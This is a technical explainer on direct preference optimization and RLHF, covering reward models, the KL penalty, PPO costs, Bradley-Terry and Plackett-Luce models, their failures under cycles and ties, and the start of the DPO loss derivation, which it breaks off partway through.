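# Direct Preference Optimization and the Reward-Model View of Learning from Human Feedback

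## How language models are trained on human comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, developers first use human comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that score well. DPO starts from the same objective but trains the language model directly on the comparisons with one ordinary loss function, so it needs neither the separate network nor the trial and error.

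Before that procedure was used on language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They compared pairs of short video clips, or paid contractors to do so. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change its style. For summaries they used 60,000, but the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick check on accuracy. They called these models "smart copiers". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised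 their labelers more closely in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in, using three steps that became the standard recipe. Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest resulting model, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

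### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Reinforcement learning has a name for any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions: a policy. Here the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole answer y, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x. Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product with one factor per token, and its logarithm is a sum:

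log π(y|x) = log π(first token | x) + log π(second token | x, first token) + …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6 (all logarithms here are natural). Any particular answer of several hundred tokens, even a very good one, has an extremely small probability, so the absolute number is not very useful. Nearly everything that follows depends instead on the ratio of an answer's probability under one model to its probability under another.

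Pretraining teaches the model to continue text from the internet, which is not the same as answering well. The first correction is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and training raises the log-probability of each token in those answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors.

Imitation has limits, though. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, the loss does not depend on how much an error matters, so inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym both count as departures from the human text. The loss also rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations along with good ones. Finally, people have to write the demonstrations, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

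### Why comparisons and not grades

Researchers can also ask people for a grade, such as a score out of ten, instead of a comparison. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute scores in early experiments and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues report the same problem with grades for video clips.

A more direct test comes from outside language modelling. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 workers for each task. Some workers gave each item a number, and others compared two items at a time. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups. When workers judged the areas of circles, 6% of the direct comparisons were wrong, as were 17% of those derived from numbers. Comparing produced fewer errors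 in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them.

The exception was the rating of advertising tag-lines, which is closer to judging a chatbot's answers than judging circles is. There is no right answer when rating a tag-line, so "error" here means disagreement among workers. It was 44% for comparisons and 42% for grades. For the relevance of search results, the other task without a right answer, comparisons did slightly better (31% against 35%). On matters of taste, the gain in consistency looks small and the gain in speed looks more dependable. Comparisons also avoid the problem that people use a grading scale differently, so that one person's seven means the same as another's five.

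Language models also seem to judge text better when they compare pairs than when they rate each item separately. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo judged the writing style of a small set of documents. Its ranking agreed more closely with the human ranking when it compared pairs (a rank correlation of 0.79) than when it rated each document from 1 to 10 (0.61).

Human comparisons are still noisy. The labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who judged the same pair in two sessions preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Numerical scores can be inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the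 typical annotator in PRISM, a widely used feedback dataset, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. A method that learns from such judgements has to allow for people sometimes preferring the worse answer.

### The three steps and the objective

Standard RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, and this copy is the reference policy, π_ref.

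Next, developers sample several answers to each prompt and ask people which are better. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number r(x,y), the score of answer y to prompt x. Training pushes the score of y_w above the score of y_l, using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons.

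In the last step the developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset and answers sampled from π, so changing the policy also changes which answers are scored. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), again over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

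As a simple example of this trade-off, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1. The reference policy gives B with probability 0.2, and β is 0.5.

| Probability of B under π | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

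Without the penalty, the best policy would always answer B. With the penalty, always answering B scores slightly lower than doing no training (0.195 against 0.200), and the best policy answers B about 65% of the time. If β falls to 0.1, the best policy answers B more than 99.9% of the time.

One can also apply the penalty to each answer separately, by subtracting β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from its reward. At the optimum, where B has a probability of 65%, B is more probable than under π_ref, so its reward falls by 0.59, from 1 to 0.41. A is less probable than under π_ref, so its reward rises from 0 to 0.41. The adjusted rewards are equal, so shifting probability from one answer to the other would bring no further gain.

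The penalty holds the policy back from the highest-scoring answers mainly because the score is an estimate. The reward model was trained only on certain kinds of answers, and the policy can produce answers unlike these that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy near the answers in the training data, and also to discourage it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only the style of a continuation.

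### What PPO does and what it costs

Supervised training uses gradients, which measure how the loss changes when the network's weights move a little. This method cannot be applied directly to the reward, because the reward depends on the weights only through a string of sampled tokens, and the sampling step cannot be differentiated. Reinforcement learning instead has the policy write answers, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for robotics simulations and Atari games.

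In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. Another network, the critic or value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to a worse one.

Sampling answers takes a lot of computation, so PPO makes several passes over each batch. This is risky because the policy soon differs from the one that generated the answers, so PPO clips the update. With the setting that Schulman and colleagues favour, if a token had probability 0.10 at the start of the round, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and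 a version with no limit on the update averaged −0.39.

The clip limits how far the policy moves within one round, but it resets in the next, so many small steps within the clip could still take the policy far from where it began. Only the KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from π_ref.

All this takes at least four networks, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as the policy (or "actor"), the critic, the reward model and the reference policy. The last two need less memory because they never change. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives the memory required as 16 bytes per parameter for a network being trained with a common optimizer and 2 bytes for a frozen one. At those rates, four networks of 7 billion parameters each need 252 gigabytes, not counting working memory, while supervised fine-tuning of one such network needs 112.

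Writing new answers is also slow. The network can process all the tokens of an existing answer in one pass, but writing a new 500-token answer takes 500 passes, one after another, because each token depends on those before it. These passes also use the hardware inefficiently because the chips typically spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating, as *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) explains. Newer algorithms such as GRPO and DAPO, which that paper covers alongside PPO, go through the same cycle of writing, scoring and updating. The share of total time spent on writing varies widely. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68%. *Unlocking the Critic* measured 31% on a model with 4 billion parameters, or 181 seconds of a 582-second step, and updating the critic took nearly as long.

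In work by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy generated 2 million answers per training run, compared with at most about 60,000 human judgements. Having people score every answer would have been impractical, which is why a reward model is needed in practice.

### Offline and online data

Comparisons can be offline or online. Offline comparisons exist before the policy's training begins and usually use answers from the reference policy or other models. Online comparisons use answers that the policy generates during training, so developers can update the reward model as the policy changes.

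Collecting comparisons online, as the model trains, can work much better than collecting them all at the start. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers preferred the online version of their Reddit summarizer to the offline one 71% of the time, but on their simpler style tasks the two versions performed about equally well. Online collection is awkward to run because training has to wait for people to make the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies trained with PPO.

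PPO trains on new answers even when all the human comparisons were collected before the policy is trained, because the policy keeps generating text and the reward model keeps scoring it. A method that trained the policy only on the stored comparisons would lack this feedback on new answers, and whether that matters is one of the main points of dispute about DPO.

The human input to the last two steps is a set of comparisons, and the output is a policy. Getting from one to the other takes a reward model, a critic and perhaps millions of sampled answers, all to find the policy that maximises an objective. In the two-answer case, finding that policy takes a line of arithmetic. If every reward function has its own best policy, then choosing a policy already amounts to choosing a reward function. It may therefore be possible to fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without these intermediate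 steps.

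## Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce: turning comparisons into scores

Fitting a model to human comparisons requires an assumption about how the comparisons arise. DPO and two-stage RLHF both use the one Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their model, every answer has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other. If this assumption is wrong, DPO still has the problem, even though it replaces reinforcement learning with a supervised loss. Robin Plackett's 1975 model, which builds on a 1959 book by Duncan Luce, extends the idea to rankings of several answers.

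### From scores to probabilities

With r(x,y) again standing for an answer's score, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

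If three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have scores 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731. B beats C with the same probability, because their scores also differ by 1, and A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The odds that A beats B are 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.718 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.718 is 1. In general, the log-odds of a comparison, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference between the two scores.

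One justification for the formula is that people judge with random error. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) set the model up this way in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. An answer's appeal to a rater at a given moment is its fixed score plus an error, and the rater picks whichever answer appeals more. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right), the difference between two errors follows a logistic curve, and y₁ wins with exactly the probability above. Independence is a strong assumption, and it causes problems when two answers are alike.

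### Rankings as a series of choices

Luce started instead from the choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what other answers are on offer. If people are choosing among A, B and C and C is removed, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same and the two must now add up to 1, so each becomes its old value divided by their old sum. Every answer therefore has a fixed weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the answers on offer. Writing each weight as exp(r) gives the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers.

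In the example the weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A person picks A as the best of the three with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. A is 2.718 times as likely to be picked as B, the same ratio as when the two were compared alone.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. A person picks the best answer, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until none are left. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

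P(A, B, C) = e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) × e⁰/e⁰ = 0.665 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.486

For K answers, with y₍₁₎ ranked best and y₍K₎ worst, it is

P(y₍₁₎, …, y₍K₎) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x,y₍ₖ₎)) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(r(x,y₍ⱼ₎))

where k runs from 1 to K. With two answers the last factor is 1 and the first is the Bradley-Terry formula. Larger rankings also contain it. A is ahead of B in three of the six possible rankings of the example: A, B, C (probability 0.486), A, C, B (0.179) and C, A, B (0.066). Together these come to 0.731, the probability that A beats B in a direct comparison.

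### The loss that fits a reward model

In practice the comparisons are known and the scores are not. Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. One comparison has probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), and a set of independent comparisons has the product of these probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the best fit into the smallest value. The result is the loss that developers minimise when they train a reward model:

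L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

The average is over the preference pairs in the dataset. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.127. The loss is 0.693 if the scores are equal and 2.127 if the preferred answer scores 2 points less. Training increases d, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to d has magnitude 1 − σ(d), which is the probability the reward model currently gives to the rejected answer being preferred. This magnitude is 0.881 when the rejected answer scores 2 points more and 0.119 when the preferred answer does.

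The loss depends on how often an answer wins, as well as on which answer wins more. Suppose many people compare the same pair and a share p of them prefer y₁. The average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so it is smallest where σ(d) = p. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, the loss is therefore smallest when A scores 1 higher than B. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of numerical features of the answer, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

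OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings by splitting each one into all its pairs and averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over them, rather than using the Plackett-Luce formula. Shuffling the pairs into one large dataset caused the model to overfit after a single pass, since each answer in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs and could drive eight separate updates. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same update, which also saved computation because the network had to process each answer only once.

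Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as if people had judged them separately. For the ranking A, B, C, the product of the three pair probabilities is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471, against 0.486 under Plackett-Luce. Over all six rankings, the products add up to only 0.873. The remaining 0.127 is the probability of circular outcomes, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. Splitting also turns one ranking of nine answers into 36 pieces of evidence, although the labeler made only eight choices. Given enough data and a correct model, both methods find the same scores, because Plackett-Luce implies the Bradley-Terry probability for every pair, but the scores can differ when the model is wrong. DPO has a version of each likelihood.

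### What comparisons leave open

Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would fit the example as well as 2, 1 and 0. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to all the scores does not change any probability. In the ranking formula, exp(r + f) = exp(f) exp(r), so the factor exp(f) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels.

The shift can be different for every prompt, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt contain no information about whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another, or whether all the answers to a prompt are bad. InstructGPT's developers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that human demonstrations averaged 0. Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability that A beats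 B from 73.1% to 88.1%.

The scores can shift more freely when the data fall into separate groups. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across these pairs, any number can be added to the scores of C and D alone without changing the fit to the data. Weak links between groups leave their relative scores poorly determined. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measured how well several datasets linked the kinds of answers on which they later tested their reward models. They trained each model on 10,000 pairs and tested it on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions. HH-RLHF, which focuses heavily on safety, produced larger score differences than SHP but linked the test answers about a fifth as strongly. The model trained on HH-RLHF ordered 74% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 78%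 for the one trained on SHP. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

The likelihood may also have no maximum at finite scores. Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. If their scores differ by d, the probability of that record is σ(d)¹⁰, which is 0.935 at d = 5 and 0.9995 at d = 10. Increasing d always improves the fit, so the best score for A is infinite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that finite best scores exist if every answer has at least one win against every other, and that they are unique up to adding the same constant to every score.

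Preference data for language models often fail this condition, because many pairs have been judged only once, so the preferred answer has won every time. A real reward model still has finite scores because training stops after a limited number of steps and the same weights are used for many prompts. But the loss itself sets no limit on the difference between two scores. IPO, a method related to DPO, uses a different loss partly because of such near-certain preferences.

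### Near-duplicates and ties

The choice axiom gives odd results when two answers are nearly the same. If a rater chooses among A, B and a copy of A with one comma moved, the copy has the same weight as A, so the chance that the rater picks B falls from 0.269 to 0.155. More plausibly, the rater would still pick B about 27% of the time and divide the rest between the two versions of A. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half of a city's red buses blue should not reduce the share of people who drive.

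The same difficulty arises when raters compare only two answers at a time. Suppose A′ is A with one wrong date corrected, and raters prefer A′ to A 95% of the time. The model must then score A′ 2.94 points higher than A. Since A beats B 73% of the time, the model predicts that A′ will beat B 98% of the time. But if raters choose between A and B mainly by style, correcting the date will barely change how often they prefer the answer to B. Raters like or dislike A and A′ for the same reasons, so their errors in judging the two largely cancel, and they choose by the date. The model assumes independent errors, which would not cancel in this way.

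Developers sometimes create such pairs on purpose, by editing a poor answer to make the preferred one. Pukdee and colleagues warn against assuming Bradley-Terry for these data. They prove that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋ respectively. The score is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), which is high when an answer is much more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Editing makes the preferred answer depend on the rejected one, so the guarantee no longer applies.

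Ties are a simpler problem. Bradley-Terry gives them no probability, even when two answers have identical scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried two older extensions of the model in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time. With that setting, comparing A with B, whose scores differ by 1, gives the following probabilities.

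| Outcome | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.731 | 0.475 | 0.387 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.415 | 0.470 |
| B wins | 0.269 | 0.109 | 0.143 |

Davidson's model preserves the choice axiom for pairs, so A still wins 2.718 times as often as B. Discarding ties would therefore waste data but leave the scores correct. Under the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties would distort the scores, because A wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.47 instead of 1.

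Developers commonly discard close pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 used only pairs in which raters had marked one answer as better or significantly better, and the developers of Qwen2 paired the best of several answers with the worst. When Chen and colleagues tested translation and summarization, adding nearly tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one answer still labelled the winner, made the results worse, but adding the same pairs as explicit ties, with either extension, did not. They identified ties by automatic scores, though, and people may call two answers equal for other reasons. In translation, for example, a tied pair was the two out of 32 candidate translations with the closest quality scores.

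### Why a consistent order is not enough

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. These preferences give a consistent order of A, B, C, but no Bradley-Terry scores can produce all three probabilities. A probability of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.847, so A must score 0.847 more than B, and B must score 0.847 more than C. A then scores 1.695 more than C and should beat it with probability 0.845, not 0.7.

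If 40% of raters always follow the order A, B, C and the other 60% toss a coin, A beats B in 40% + 30% = 70% of comparisons, and B beats C and A beats C at the same rate. Bradley-Terry cannot fit these votes. It requires larger differences in quality to produce more lopsided votes, so A would have to beat C more often than it beats B.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test, which adds up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Any set of scores gives zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the example with 0.7 throughout, the sum is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847, so no set of scores fits.

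Conversely, if the sum is zero around every triangle, suitable scores exist. We can pick any answer y₀ and let each answer's score be its log-odds against y₀. For any two answers y and y′, the sum around the triangle they form with y₀ is zero, so the log-odds of y over y′ equal the difference between their scores. Bradley-Terry therefore holds exactly when the sum is zero around every triangle.

Wills and colleagues measure the failure by the average squared sum over randomly chosen triples of answers, which they call the triangle-curl. To find how much the failure raises the logistic loss, they compare the loss from the best available scores with the lowest possible loss, which comes from predicting every pair's true probability. They bound the difference by two terms. One depends on how well the network can represent the best scores, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The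 other is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which a larger network cannot change because it depends only on people's preferences.

In the example, if all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are 0.576, 0 and −0.576. These scores give probabilities of 0.640 for A over B, 0.640 for B over C and 0.760 for A over C, while the true probability is 0.7 for each. The average loss is 0.0084 above its minimum of 0.611. Wills and colleagues assume that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, so the same answer can come up twice. Under that assumption, the excess loss is 0.0056, fairly close to their bound of 0.0066.

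Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, because an upper bound alone does not show that the error is unavoidable. The lower bound holds only for scores clipped to a fixed range and for preference probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. The three-answer example needs no clipping, because no three scores can achieve an excess below 0.0084.

### Cycles and raters who disagree

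Cyclic preferences are the extreme case. Dong and colleagues consider three answers in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2 = 2.08. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which predicts 50% for every pair. The excess loss is 0.057, about seven times that in the example with a consistent order, and the reward model learns nothing from the comparisons.

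Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters each follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The first gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, the second gives them 0, 2 and 1, and the third gives them 1, 0 and 2. A beats B with probability 0.731 for the first and third raters and 0.119 for the second, which averages 0.527. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A just as often, so the pooled data form a cycle. If the raters became more certain, these majorities would approach 2/3.

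Dong and colleagues also show that how a reward model represents answers affects which cycles it can detect. If it cannot distinguish two answers, it must give them equal scores, and it cannot detect any cycle that depends on the difference between them. They split the excess loss into a part caused by failing to distinguish answers, which falls as the representation becomes more detailed, and a part caused by inconsistency among the preferences the model can still distinguish, which tends to rise. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and synthetic data, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

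A richer description that preserves every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce all of the coarser one's scores. If both are fitted perfectly to the same comparisons, the richer description's total loss cannot be higher. A higher loss must therefore come from how the scores were fitted, and it does not show that the coarser description is better in principle.

Even without cycles, a single score may not reflect any actual user's preferences. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical" user and ask how well satisfying that user serves the actual ones. In their model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by Bradley-Terry with sharpness k, so the probability of preferring the first to the second is σ(k × (first value − second value)). With k = 5, a user prefers an answer of value 1 to one of value 0 in 99.3% of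 comparisons.

Simple numbers illustrate their argument about the limits of comparisons. Suppose one user in five values A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With k = 5, A wins about half of its comparisons, because the first group almost always picks it and the second picks the other answer only somewhat more often than not. Every other answer also wins about half, but A is worth 0.20 to users on average and each of the others only 0.08. If each user supplies only one comparison, no amount of data is enough to identify A.

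Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the ratio between the best possible average value and the average value a method achieves. At k = 5, no method that receives one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below 2.53. Without a limit on divergence from the reference policy, RLHF's worst-case distortion is above 2.53 but no more than 6.4, and DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. With such a limit, the worst-case distortion of both can grow exponentially with k. These figures are for the most unfavourable populations rather than typical ones.

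The bad cases arise partly from the mix of pairs in the data. An answer's fitted score depends on the share of comparisons it wins, and so on which answers it is compared with. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. If we add a thousand copies of C, A and B are each compared almost entirely with C and win 70% of the time, so their fitted scores become almost equal. Raters still prefer A to B 70% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the copies would not change the gap between the two scores. When the policy rarely writes C, its choice is mainly between A and B, but their scores come almost entirely from comparisons with C.

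### The case for keeping the model

Bradley-Terry can be a good approximation even when it does not hold exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the loss then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In their tests on artificial data that violated Bradley-Terry, more comparisons brought the scores closer to those of the closest model but did not remove that model's own error. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores, measured against those of the closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07, compared with a fall from 0.07 to 0.03 on data that satisfied Bradley-Terry.

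That error may be acceptable. In the example with 0.7 for every pair, the scores miss each probability by about 0.06 but favour the right answer every time. More generally, Wills and colleagues show that a reward model's accuracy falls short of the best possible predictor's by at most the square root of twice its excess loss. This bound is loose for small examples. Here, an excess loss of 0.0056 allows a shortfall of up to 11 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero. Still, the bound means that a small triangle-curl can do only limited damage to the order, provided the network is large enough and has enough data.

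The alternatives also need more information. For nine answers, a model with no structure needs a separate probability for every pair, while Bradley-Terry needs only eight score differences. People can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of answers from a language model, and scores make it possible to predict the rest. Scores also give the policy something to maximise, which a circular preference does not. Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores by looking for a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible distortion, 2.53 at k = 5, but it has to solve a game between two policies. DPO keeps the scores and the Bradley-Terry loss, and changes only where the scores come from.

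## Deriving the DPO loss for pairs and for rankings

DPO can compute the scores from the policy itself because the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for a given reward has a known formula. Rafailov and colleagues solve that formula to find the reward for which a given policy is best, then put that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. Suppose that π can be any probability distribution over answers and that π_ref gives every answer a probability above zero. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the best policy minimises

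E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β] = E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) )]

The inner denominator is almost a policy. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, but the results do not add up to 1. Their sum is called the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

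and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), so only the divergence matters. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof uses the fact that log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Summing over the answers that π can write,

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π log(π*/π) ≤ Σ π (π*/π − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

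π* is therefore the only optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

The formula gives the same answer as the table for the two-answer prompt, where β was 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478, so Z(x) is 2.278 and B's probability is 1.478/2.278, or 65%. The maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x) = 0.41. Any other policy π scores lower by β KL(π‖π*).

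With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the reference probabilities cancel, and the best policy assigns probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to answers A, B and C, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0. A person following Luce's rule would pick each answer as the best of the three with the same probabilities.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens alone. The formula defines the best policy but gives no practical way to sample from it, so standard RLHF searches for that policy with PPO.

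### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to an answer. The second is still intractable, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The table shows this for the running example with β = 1, first with the uniform reference policy and then with one that favours the worst answer. "Log-ratio" means log(π*/π_ref).

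| Answer | Score | Uniform π_ref | π* | Log-ratio | Skewed π_ref | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.1 | 0.343 | 1.232 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 | 0.3 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 | 0.6 | 0.279 | −0.768 |

In both sets, the log-ratios of neighbouring answers differ by exactly 1, as their scores do. Each log-ratio is lower than its score by log Z(x), which is 1.309 in the first case and 0.768 in the second.

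With the skewed reference, the best policy produces B more often than A, even though A has the higher score, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that rarely produces A. In this example, A becomes the most probable answer once β is below 0.91. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proves a condition of the same form for a related ranking loss: β must be small compared with the ratio of the reward gap to the reference policy's bias towards the worse answer. A high score means that the policy has raised an answer's probability, but the answer may still be improbable.

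Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and β log Z(x) drops out of that difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

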